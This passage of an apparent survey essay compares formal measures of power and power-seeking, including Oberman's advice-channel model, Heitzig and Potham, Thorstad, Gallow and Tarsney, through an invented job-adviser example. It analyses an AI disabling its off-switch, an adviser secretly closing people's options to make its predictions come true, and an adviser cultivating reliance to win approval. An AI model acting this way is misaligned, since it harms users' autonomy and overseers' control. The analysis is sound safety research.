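Capability also depends on a forecast of what the person would do. If an AI assumed the person never followed advice, it would put their power at 1.585 bits instead of the correct 0.78. Heitzig and Potham accept the risk that an AI could have convenient but inaccurate models of people, and they call for independent attempts to break their whole approach.

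They still see the dependence on behaviour as an advantage over empowerment, because maximising empowerment amounts to assuming that the person is fully rational. A person who makes mistakes can lose track of a very long menu, for example, so an AI that took this into account would offer a shorter one. Their AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In their model, one request is best if the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99.

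A measure based on actual behaviour can miss a loss of power, as the bottom row of the table shows. By this measure, an obedient person has no power left once the adviser always recommends A, so closing the other jobs takes nothing further from them. If they later stopped obeying, the closures would matter a great deal, but a measurement taken before that change would not have counted the loss.

### How far ahead to look

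Each of these measures also needs a horizon. Suppose jobs B and C are closed to an independent person but will reopen after ten steps. With γ at 0.99, the person's capability for each of those jobs is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, and their power is 1.40 bits, not far below the full 1.585. With γ at 0.9, their power is only 0.31 bits. The grid experiments used a horizon of three steps, which is long enough to detect a box in a doorway but not a route that closes several moves later.

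Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work with a fixed window of steps, and they note that this excludes goals with no end date, such as never losing one's home. A longer window can also keep adding bits to empowerment even if the extra influence is useless. The switch board, for example, gains 3 bits with every step.

### Estimating power outside small models

Heitzig and Potham proposed a learning procedure for larger worlds. It first learns how people would act for each possible goal, then learns the AI's policy and people's power together. Heitzig and Potham expect the first stage to converge reliably but are less sure about the second. They tested the procedure in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and a goal square. The AI was not told the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

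This is encouraging but very different from a conversation with a real person about a career. The 2026 paper leaves large-scale estimation to later work.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a simpler check that needs only two statistics from records of past interactions. Let p be how often people achieved the goal they were pursuing, and q how often a goal picked at random from the list would have been achieved anyway. Then goal revelation is at least

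p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the job example, with a compliance rate of 0.4 and constant promotion of A, p is 0.73 and q is 0.33. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.48 bits, and the true value is 0.72. After the adviser closes two jobs, p and q are both 0.33 and the lower bound falls to 0. The check requires a record of what people wanted, but not a prediction of what they would do in other circumstances.

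The same paper recommends using this figure to monitor an AI but not to train it, because rewarding a system for its score on a measure corrupts the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their three measures would be a safe objective by itself. A measure of people's power can reveal a loss of control and still, as a goal for the AI, give it a reason to disable its off-switch. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis of off-switches, an AI that maximises people's power would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but in one simulation where its help raised a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it would disable that button too once the chance of a pause exceeded about 1 in 11 per step.

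### The helpful adviser

Finally, suppose the adviser asks which job the person wants and always recommends that one. The person gets it whether they comply or not, so every capability is 1 and their power is 1.585 bits at any compliance rate, even if they have stopped thinking for themselves. Their power doesn't fall because Heitzig and Potham's measure uses what the adviser actually does, and this adviser never steers them away from the job they want.

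If the adviser changed its policy and recommended A to everyone, a fully compliant person would drop from 1.585 bits to 0. Some would say that this person had already lost their power before the change, and had only been lucky with their adviser. A measure of that loss would have to cover what the adviser could do as well as what it does. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* proposes this with its worst-case guarantees.

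## The view that what matters is what a person can secure despite the adviser

According to a fourth view, a person who obeys the adviser has lost their power, even if the adviser happens to be helpful. A measure of that power should count only what the person could secure by their own choices, no matter what the adviser said.

Adam Oberman of McGill University turned this idea into a formal model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026). The AI in the model can only talk. Oberman argues that being free to ignore any single answer isn't enough to make such a system safe, because safety has to last through a long relationship, in which people may gradually stop checking the answers.

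In each round, the adviser sends a message. With probability ε the person does what the message directs, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. So ε is the compliance rate from the job example, except that here the adviser's own messages can change it:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

The number η measures how strongly a message builds reliance. It is high for flattering or engaging messages and zero for plain answers. The factor 1 − ε is how much further reliance can grow, and δ is the rate at which it fades. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, and stops checking. A year later, the driver still wants to go to the same places but follows the assistant turn by turn and could not work out the route alone.

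### Four conditions on a measure of power

Oberman sets four conditions for the measure. It must not depend on a probability distribution over goals, because the model contains one person with one set of wants. It must track the ability to change outcomes rather than the luck of having good ones ahead. It must be zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and when the person always complies, it must equal the power of an AI that acts directly. Finally, it must allow subtraction, so that one can calculate how much a person has lost.

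POWER fails the conditions about goals and luck because it averages over reward functions, which critics of the theorems have attacked, and gives a high score to a party that collects large rewards whatever it does. In a mild case from the job example, only one job is open, so there is nothing to choose, yet POWER is still 1/2. Empowerment does not have these faults, but a loss in bits doesn't measure what the person can still attain by their own standards, so Oberman rejects it on the last condition.

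He also measures the person by what they can still secure, but the adviser by how far it could push events from the course they would otherwise take. The adviser's ability to cause damage counts in full.

### Guaranteed value

The person's measure is the value of a game against the worst possible adviser:

W_u(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V_u(π, σ)

Here x is the state of the world and u is a utility function, which assigns a value to each action the person might take in each state. The person chooses a plan π, the adviser chooses messages σ to make that plan turn out as badly as possible, and V_u is the resulting discounted value. The plan covers only what the person does when not complying and can't depend on what the messages say. The compliance rate stays fixed within the calculation.

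Suppose someone wants job B, values it at 1 and the other jobs at 0, and has all three open. Their best plan is to go for B. The worst adviser recommends A or C, so at a compliance rate of 0.4 the person is sure of getting B only 60% of the time, and their guaranteed value is 0.6. In general it is

(1 − ε) × (value of the best job) + ε × (value of the worst job)

If the jobs are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, this comes to 0.62. (These figures ignore discounting and, like those below, are arithmetic on the invented example.)

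Oberman defines the person's power as the collection of guaranteed values, one for every utility function they could have. For the three simplest cases, in which the person cares only about A, only about B or only about C, the values are (0.6, 0.6, 0.6).

The adviser's power is the largest shift it can cause in what the person does and where they end up, compared with what would have happened without it. Oberman measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two forecasts. If someone was certain to take B, recommending A at a compliance rate of 0.4 lowers the probability of B from 1 to 0.6, a shift of 0.4. The largest shift in a single step always equals the compliance rate, ε, provided some message directs the person to do something they would not have done.

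This is close to Dahl's measure of power. When we don't know which job the person wants, both give 0.27 for the effect of recommending A. Oberman concedes that the measure is blunt. An adviser that could move people to a slightly worse job scores the same as one that could, with the same probability, lead them to disaster.

### A ranking that every goal must agree on

On this definition, one position is at least as powerful as another only if its guaranteed value is at least as high for every utility function. If one position has the higher guaranteed value under one utility function and the other has it under another, the positions are unranked. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. Each has an advantage the other lacks, so saying who has more power requires some further judgement.

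When the adviser has no influence, one position ranks as at least as powerful as another exactly when it offers every future that the other offers. POWER and other measures that never fall when futures are added can't contradict this ranking, though they may differ from one another on pairs it leaves unranked.

Avoiding a distribution over goals therefore leaves some situations unranked. For example, one person might be able to choose between A and B, while another can only have C. Turner and colleagues can rank the first person's situation higher for most distributions because they allow outcomes to be swapped. Under the stricter ranking, the two situations are incomparable, because someone who wants C is better off in the second.

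### Why more compliance means weaker guarantees

Oberman proves that, for any utility function, raising the compliance rate never raises a guaranteed value. The proof assumes that for any action the person could take, some message (or random mixture of messages) directs exactly that action and leads to the same results.

Given this assumption, an adviser with more influence can imitate one with less. For example, an adviser with a compliance rate of 0.4 can imitate one with a rate of 0.2. Half the time, it sends what the weaker adviser would have sent. The other half, it directs an action drawn with the same probabilities the person would use. The person then follows the weaker adviser's directions with probability 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 and acts as they would have anyway with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, just as they would with the weaker adviser.

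So the stronger adviser could do any harm the weaker one could. For each plan the person might follow, the worst case at 0.4 is at least as bad as at 0.2, so the same holds for their best plan. The argument does not depend on what the person wants, so it covers every utility function.

The result can fail without the echo assumption. For example, if every message an assistant could send described a better route than the driver could find alone, more compliance would raise the driver's guaranteed value. Oberman considers the assumption realistic for a language model, which can produce any text up to some length.

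If each round's payoff is between 0 and 1, compliance also lowers the person's guaranteed value by at most ε/(1 − γ)², out of a maximum possible total of 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at only 0.05, the limit is 5 out of 10. Slight influence can do this much damage because one bad step may spoil every later round.

### Closing the jobs

The lemma covers compliance but not the closing of options, which the ranking handles less well. Suppose the adviser permanently closes B and C and can then only advise. The person ends up in A whatever the adviser says, so the guarantees are (1, 0, 0) at every compliance rate.

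| Compliance rate ε | Guarantees, jobs open | Guarantees, only A open | Narrowing ranks as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | a loss |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (1, 0, 0) | unranked |
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | a gain |

For an independent person, the ranking gives the answer most people would expect. At a compliance rate of 0.4 it gives no answer, because someone who wants A is now safe from bad advice, while someone who wants B has lost everything. The same is true at every rate strictly between 0 and 1, which covers nearly all real people. Some people who prefer B even gain guaranteed value. At a rate of 0.4, it rises from 0.6 to 0.9 for someone who values A at 0.9, B at 1 and C at 0.

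In the bottom row, an obedient person with three open jobs ends up in whichever one the adviser picks, so being stuck in A counts as at least as good for every utility function. But this person has no control over the outcome in either position. The gain comes entirely from removing the worst case, which seems to conflict with the condition that a measure should track steering and not luck.

Oberman gets a single number by using the utility function the person had at the start. This settles each case only if we know what the person wants. If we don't, and average over the three jobs instead, the guaranteed value goes from 1 − ε to 1/3, so narrowing is a loss when ε is below 2/3 and a gain when it is above. But averaging requires a probability distribution over goals, which the measure was meant to avoid.

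### Three parts of a loss

With the starting utility function fixed, Oberman splits the person's total loss into three parts:

total loss = steering already done + guarantees lost − credit for benevolence

"Steering already done" is the difference between what the person could have attained alone at the start and what they could attain alone now. "Guarantees lost" is the difference between what they could attain alone now and what they can guarantee with the adviser present. The "credit" is how much better they can expect to do with this adviser than with the worst one.

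Narrowing belongs to steering already done, since the closed jobs would stay closed even if the adviser disappeared. Here are the figures at a compliance rate of 0.4, with an adviser that always recommends A:

| Person wants | Jobs open | Steering done | Guarantees lost | Credit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all three | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A | only A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | all three | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
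| B | only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The split gives a much more sensible result than the ranking did. Someone who wanted B goes from a loss of 0.4 to a loss of 1, and someone who wanted A loses nothing. Closing the jobs leaves nothing for bad advice to spoil, so the guarantees lost fall from 0.4 to 0, and anyone who tracked only that column would wrongly record an improvement.

Oberman's adviser, unlike the one in the job example, cannot let a deadline pass, but it can still narrow a person's options by talking them into something they can't undo. In one of his examples, a person starts in a good state and moves permanently to a bad one if they comply with a certain message. With a steady 10% chance of complying each round, they have a 35% chance of still being in the good state after ten rounds and a 12% chance after twenty. Nearly all the value is eventually lost.

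The credit for benevolence matters most when the adviser only recommends what the person would choose anyway. Suppose that in every round the person chooses between a hard task that they value and an easy one that they don't, and that without advice they would always choose the hard one. The adviser always recommends the hard one too. Outcomes are perfect, but at a compliance rate of 0.4 the guaranteed value is only 0.6 per round, because the person would switch to the easy task 40% of the time if the adviser recommended it. The credit of 0.4 cancels the lost guarantee, so the total loss is zero and the person's dependence on the adviser is visible only in the separate terms.

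### The doorkeeper

Oberman explains the use of the worst case by pointing to republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that understands freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to someone else's will. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, by Pettit, the tradition's leading contemporary theorist, contrasts this view with two others. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is unfree only if something blocks the option they prefer. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, and held that every option must be open, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit adds that no one else may have the power to close an option at will. The slave of a kindly master is therefore unfree, even if the master lets them do as they please.

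The figures above cover only cases where the closure either has or hasn't happened, so they leave out the adviser's ability to close jobs. If we include that ability, the guarantees with all the jobs open are (0, 0, 0) at any compliance rate, because the adviser could always leave only a job the person doesn't want. Once it has closed B and C for good, they are (1, 0, 0). On this measure, the person loses all their guarantees when the adviser becomes able to close jobs, and regains one when it closes B and C.

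Pettit would hardly call the closure a recovery, since he treats removing an option as a clear case of control. He also counts two subtler kinds of interference: attaching a penalty to an option, and misleading someone about what it is. An adviser is well placed to mislead people, but guaranteed value accounts for this only if the lie works by getting them to comply. For Pettit, domination also comes in degrees, which depend partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. The worst case doesn't reflect this, so an adviser that could ruin someone without consequence is treated like one that would be shut down for trying.

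An old objection is that non-domination is just security against interference, so a slave whose master is certain never to interfere has nothing more to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* answers that there are two ways to reduce the interference someone can expect: make the master a better person, or make him less of a master. Republicans want the second. Guaranteed value is similar, because it doesn't change when the adviser becomes kinder but does improve when people comply less.

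Republican theorists object only to power that the affected person doesn't control. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only with 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he answers to her, so he doesn't dominate her. Someone who wants to stop dithering might likewise ask an adviser to close off two jobs. Oberman's minimum is taken over every message in the model, so a modeller who wants to respect this distinction has to leave out any message the person can reliably forbid.

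Some philosophers have argued on republican grounds that even a friendly superintelligent AI would leave people unfree, because it could interfere whenever it liked. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. A perfectly good God could also interfere at will, and nobody could remove God from power. The argument therefore implies that we should want God not to exist, so anyone who wants God to exist must reject one of its premises. This challenges the idea that domination is always bad. It doesn't affect the measurement of what a person can secure despite the adviser, since a person can lose guarantees and still be glad to have the adviser.

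### Power as the harm a partner could do

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) uses a similar worst case in training teams of AI agents. It aims to stop agents from depending so heavily on a teammate that one failure would ruin everyone's results. It defines one agent's power over another as how much it could reduce the other's reward by acting as harmfully as possible for a single step.

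In one of Li and Dennis's games, an agent earns 3 from playing X if its partner cooperates and 0 if the partner attacks, while playing Y earns 2 in both cases. Playing X gives the partner 3 units of power, and playing Y gives it none. Li and Dennis subtract λ times the partner's power from the agent's reward, which makes X worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent switches to Y when λ is above 1/3. An agent that cared only about guaranteed value would play Y whatever the odds of an attack. Choosing this way would often be a poor strategy, but Oberman uses guaranteed value to measure a person's position, not to recommend a strategy.

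In the jobs example, this measure of power equals the credit for benevolence. The adviser that always recommends A, at a compliance rate of 0.4, could reduce the value for someone who wants A from 1 to 0.6, so its power over them is 0.4. Someone who wants B is already getting the worst advice available, so the adviser's power over them is 0. The measure shows how much a person depends on the adviser's continued goodwill, but does not count the harm the adviser is already doing.

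Li and Dennis penalise power in every situation, including those that should never arise. If they penalised power only at the start, agents would stop guarding against a partner once it had failed, because the model doesn't include a second failure. Both of their training methods reduced power in a game inspired by the cooking game Overcooked, compared with training on task reward alone.

### Steering a whole population

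Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for companies whose algorithms affect many people, such as video platforms:

P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is a current fact about person u, such as how long they watch a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) is the value it would have if the company took action f. The investigator decides which people, actions and facts to include and how to measure distance.

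In the jobs example, the distance is 1 if the adviser changes which job a person takes and 0 if it doesn't, compared with a world without advice. At a compliance rate of 0.4, recommending A to everyone moves 40% of the two-thirds who wanted something else, or 0.27 of the population. If the adviser knew what each person wanted, it could tailor its recommendations and move 0.4 of the population. If it could also close jobs, it could move 0.67 by treating everyone the same and 1 by treating each person differently. Hardt and colleagues likewise prove, in a simple market model, that a company has the most performative power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. Good outside options reduce that power, and competition between two companies with interchangeable services can eliminate it.

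They also distinguish between a company that predicts accurately by learning from existing data and one that does so by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They prove that steering can beat learning by at most 4 × L × P, where L is how sensitive the company's loss is to changes in the data and P is its performative power. A company with little performative power therefore has little to gain from steering. The adviser that closes two jobs is an extreme case of steering. Its recommendation is in effect a prediction of which job the person will take, and closing the others makes that prediction come true.

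An investigator can estimate performative power without knowing the company's aims, and the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on it. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the measure can assess what a platform could do or what it has already done. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied it to online search. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random, and analysed tens of thousands of clicks by users to measure the effect.

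No comparable experiment exists for guaranteed value, which depends on the worst thing an adviser could say. But performative power measures how much people change, not whether they are worse off. Talking someone out of a terrible job counts the same as talking them into it, unless the investigator chooses a distance measure that reflects harm.

### When building reliance pays

An adviser that can only talk can also steer people by raising the compliance rate itself. Oberman works out when this is worthwhile for an adviser that earns the user's approval in each round. A plain, helpful answer earns the most approval for its content. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it earns c less. But people who already rely on the adviser question it less and rate it higher, which adds α × ε to its approval in every round.

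Building reliance for one round costs c now and raises ε by η × (1 − ε). If reliance never fades, the increase pays in every later round, and those rounds have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ). So it is worthwhile when

α × η × (1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c

With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, an adviser that starts with no influence should build reliance only if γ is above 1/2. If γ is 0.45, it always gives plain answers. If γ is 0.55, building reliance in the first round gains it 0.122, which is more than c, and raises ε from 0 to 0.10. The second round gains it 0.110 and raises ε to 0.19. A third round would gain it 0.099, slightly less than c, so the adviser stops.

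More patient advisers build more reliance before stopping. When γ is 0.9, they stop only once ε reaches at least 0.89, and when γ is 0.99, only once it reaches about 0.99. If reliance fades, the adviser may have to keep rebuilding it. In one case Oberman computed, with η at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.9, the best policy is to build reliance in every round, and ε settles at 2/3.

This result requires only one narrow reward, for approval, whereas the power-seeking theorems concern most reward functions. It therefore doesn't show how common such incentives are. It also assumes that people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly. If α were zero, the adviser would never gain by building reliance.

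In the job example, this last assumption isn't needed. The adviser's match rate with all jobs open is 1/3 + (2/3) × ε, so a reward for being right already increases with compliance, and α is 2/3. If the person faced a new choice of three jobs in each round, and c and η were still 0.1, an adviser that could only talk would benefit from building reliance whenever γ was above 0.6. If the adviser could also close two jobs each time, its match rate would be 1 at any compliance rate, and it would gain nothing from building reliance.

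### People who think, change and forget

In the model, people either follow a message or act as if they had never read it. Real people also reason from advice. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who reasons this way can guarantee at least as much as the formula gives, so Oberman's figures may overstate what they lose. People who reason from advice and people who don't have the same guarantees when ε is 0 or 1. It is an open question whether more compliance always weakens the guarantees of people who reason from advice.

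The model also holds people's wants fixed. An adviser that persuaded everyone to want job A would achieve a perfect match rate with all three jobs open and no compliance. Lukes counted shaping people's wants as a form of power, and Oberman leaves it to future work.

People may also lose skills they no longer use. The split of the total loss compares the person's position with what they could have attained alone at the start, and treats their unaided ability as constant. But a driver who has followed the assistant's directions for a year may have become worse at finding the way, and would then do worse than before even after they stopped listening to it.

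Finally, a person's reliance on the adviser in the model depends on how engaging the messages are, never on whether the advice was good. That assumption suits a worst-case analysis, but many people would stop using an adviser after its advice lost them a job they wanted. The model also uses a single compliance rate, so it can't represent someone who trusts an assistant completely about routes and not at all about careers.

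## The view that the theorems predict too little for the label to matter

On a fifth view, it hardly matters whether narrowing counts as power-seeking. People worry about power-seeking because the label is supposed to help them predict what an AI will do, and sceptics argue that the theorems provide little basis for such predictions. If the sceptics are right, someone could settle whether closing the jobs is power-seeking and still have no idea whether the adviser will close them.

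### From keeping options open to disempowering people

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, that power would help agents with many different goals and that many agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Gallow makes the same point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failing.

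The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to cause a permanent catastrophe. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad considers two ways to argue from these results to disempowerment and rejects both.

An agent might need to seize resources to protect its options, but people can be a source of options too, and the agent may not value options enough to cause a catastrophe for them. High POWER need not be dangerous in itself either, since POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales would also seek it.

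Thorstad also borrows three senses of disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales. People are dominated if AIs hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they can no longer build a flourishing life, and disenfranchised if they can't influence the decisions that shape civilisation. He doubts that the theorems show that any of these is likely.

Much of this criticism is about scale, but the question of whether to call an AI power-seeking can arise without a catastrophe. In the job example, an adviser that secretly lets two deadlines pass arguably dominates one person in one decision. The criticism about prediction still applies to this example, because it concerns how the theorems count goals.

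### Dreamland

Thorstad tests that method of counting by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states there in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

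The numbers can be lopsided. Suppose an adviser with an obedient user can settle on any of three jobs or on shutdown, with independent uniform rewards. Shutdown is then best for a quarter of its goals. If 97 dream states replace the shutdown state, Dreamland is best for 97% of them. (Figures for the job example are again arithmetic.)

If we accept this conclusion, we have an easy way to make AIs safe, so the threat wasn't lasting. Someone who rejects it will probably say that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for that answer, but anyone who gives it must stop counting states, and counting states was also the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

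### Rearranged rewards

Thorstad also asks how the rearrangements of rewards used to define "most" are relevant to any actual agent. An agent acts on the rewards it has, and if it is unsure about them, its calculation already includes that uncertainty. So the rearrangements must describe other ways the agent could have turned out, and they matter only if its designers could easily have given it one of those other arrangements.

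He compares this with a choice between helping an old woman across the road and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, and swapping the two numbers would make robbery the better choice. If he could also blackmail or murder her, at −150 and −500, a crime would be the best choice in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of the values, up from one of two, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

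Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This claim about the difficulty of design is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it.

The later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar partly accounts for training, since it rearranges only the rewards of states that never came up in training. But it still treats all the remaining goals as equally likely. Thorstad's analogy also makes an assumption, because the person in it got decent values from his upbringing, and the two sides disagree about whether training gives AIs such values.

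Thorstad offers some evidence that it might. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the problem when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what a system will do when its reward favours something subtler, like a missed deadline.

### What random desires favour

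For the sake of argument, Gallow accepts the sceptics' opponents' assumption that goals are random and works out what follows. His imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, scores each way the world could turn out. The scores are independent, have the same mean, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, but when there are three or more, some can be more likely than others to come out best.

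One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to various outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Gallow measures how little it leaves to chance by

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

‖P‖ is 1 when an act's outcome is certain and smaller when the probabilities are spread out. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an act with a higher ‖P‖ is more likely to be Sia's best choice and also more likely to be her worst, because acts with a lower ‖P‖ average good outcomes with bad ones.

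At a compliance rate of 0.4, recommending A with all three jobs open leads to A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so ‖P‖ is 0.66. Closing B and C raises it to 1. Suppose the adviser has six plans, which are to recommend one of the jobs and either leave all three open or close the other two. With Gallow's normally distributed scores, a plan that closes jobs is best about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the person always followed the recommendation.

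Gallow lets Sia care about what she does as well as what results, so "A, after closing the others" and "A, with the others open" get separate scores. If the adviser cared only about which job the person ended up in, closing jobs would be best for almost every goal, as an earlier calculation showed. The prediction is therefore 62% if goals can be about both actions and results, and nearly 100% if they can be about results only. Gallow thinks real agents could care about both, which favours the lower figure.

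Another bias favors acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize under only one plan and waits under many, so she will probably wait. By the same reasoning, an adviser that could close off jobs on any of the next thirty days would tend not to do so today.

This is not a bias towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random, then other things being equal, she is more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option.

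Gallow also finds that Sia will often tend to preserve her present desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow sees no general bias towards acquiring resources or power, and no reason to assume that Sia's power and humanity's are zero-sum. He adds that a more likely choice may still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

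### When power can be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Thorstad and Gallow and defends part of the original idea. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree and ends at one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The more lotteries it can choose from, the more power it has.

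Like Gallow, he gives the agent random goals, but he assumes less about them. Any rearrangement of the agent's utilities is as likely as the original, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another, and proves how such an agent would choose between the two.

| The more powerful position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
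|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely than not to take it |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | Takes it with probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to take it as not |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | More likely than not to take it |

These results cover some familiar cases. With some idealisation, an agent that survives can do nothing and still get whatever would have happened without it, so survival never removes any of the lotteries available to it. The same is true of free information, which the agent can ignore. Tarsney points out that agents may also give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position.

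Under his definitions, the result is clear for an adviser that gains the ability to close jobs. At a compliance rate of 0.4, an adviser that can only recommend must leave every job with a probability of at least 0.2. Once it can close jobs, it can make any job certain, or produce any lottery over the three by choosing at random. It can then improve on its earlier options in every direction, so the second row of the table applies. An agent with random goals over the three jobs would take this ability if it gave up nothing to get it. The same holds at any compliance rate below 1, without assuming uniform rewards.

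They don't cover using the ability. An adviser that closes off jobs B and C has one lottery left, in which job A is certain. An adviser that leaves the jobs open and can then only recommend has many lotteries, but none that makes a job certain. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, or a relabelled copy of it, so none of the four definitions ranks them.

Tarsney proves that gaps like this are unavoidable. For three outcomes, he compares an agent that can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, with an agent that can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. In the job example, the first agent could be an adviser that closes one job to someone who ignores advice. The second is an adviser that can only recommend a job, with a compliance rate of 0.4.

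Suppose the adviser is easy to please, valuing two jobs at 1 and the third at 0. It gets 1 by ruling out the bad job and 0.8 by recommending a good one. An adviser that is hard to please, valuing only one job at 1, gets 0.5 by ruling out a job and 0.6 by recommending one. A random agent's preference between the two positions depends on how common each kind of goal is, and Tarsney's three assumptions don't determine that. POWER with uniform rewards ranks ruling out a job higher, at 0.625 against 0.6, but only because uniform rewards imply a particular mix of goals.

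So a complete ranking of positions by power can't also predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Tarsney thinks the theory is most informative about AIs with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome. Such power is attractive for nearly any goal, unless the downsides are very large or the alternative is already very good. The theory may predict little in a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want.

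The adviser that can close jobs has absolute power only within a model with three outcomes. If the person might complain and have the adviser replaced, gaining the ability to close jobs could remove some of the adviser's options, and the ranking might no longer hold.

### An adviser whose reward is known

The adviser in the example has an incentive to close jobs because it is rewarded for a correct recommendation, so we can explain its behavior without any of this uncertainty.

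Turner and colleagues say that their results also apply when the reward is known. But the theorems then describe rearrangements of the known reward, not the behaviour that reward produces. The match reward assigns a 1 to three of the nine pairs of recommendation and job, and those three 1s can be arranged in 84 ways. If the compliance rate is below 1 and the adviser can recommend only open jobs, closing is best in 61 of the 84 arrangements, leaving the jobs open is best in 20, and the other 3 are ties.

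If the adviser could also recommend a closed job, closing would be best in 81 arrangements and never worse. That change to the model raises the count from 61 to 81 but doesn't affect the real adviser's incentive. The adviser would still close the jobs if the count were 10. A statement about most rewards neither predicts nor rules out what this adviser does.

Defenders of the theorems can answer that developers know the reward they used in training, not the goal the system learned. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different training rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals, and that most settings would therefore produce power-seeking agents. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved.

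Tarsney gives a more modest defence. He argues that if most goals favour some behaviour, and developers can't be sure what goal a system has, then before releasing it they shouldn't be extremely confident that training has removed the tendency. He writes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be.

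This is a good reason to test an adviser for the tendency, but it doesn't make the label any better at predicting how this adviser will behave. To predict that, a developer would do better to work out what the training reward favours and then watch what the adviser does with deadlines.

### Does the same objection apply to the person?

The person's own POWER and Heitzig and Potham's measure also depend on a range of goals, though Oberman's guaranteed value doesn't use a distribution over them. If judging an AI by goals it will never have is a mistake, then judging a person's position by goals the person will never have might seem just as mistaken.

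The best reply is that we can consider a spread of goals for the person out of respect for what they might want, including things they probably won't want. Tarsney instead uses random goals to represent ignorance about the agent, so anyone who learns the agent's real goal should stop using them.

Suppose an independent person has a 98% chance of wanting job B and a 1% chance each of wanting A or C. If the adviser closes A and C, the person's chance of getting the job they want falls only from 100% to 98%, but their options fall from three jobs to one, or from 1.585 bits of power to 0. The lost options can matter even if the person will almost certainly choose B, because they might change their mind, and they may care about having chosen B when they could have refused it.

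This reply works only if the measure is used to judge what the person would lose. The measure can't predict whether the adviser will close off the jobs, which depends on the adviser's goal. Judging the loss still requires some forecasting, because a measure like Heitzig and Potham's needs a model of how often the person complies.

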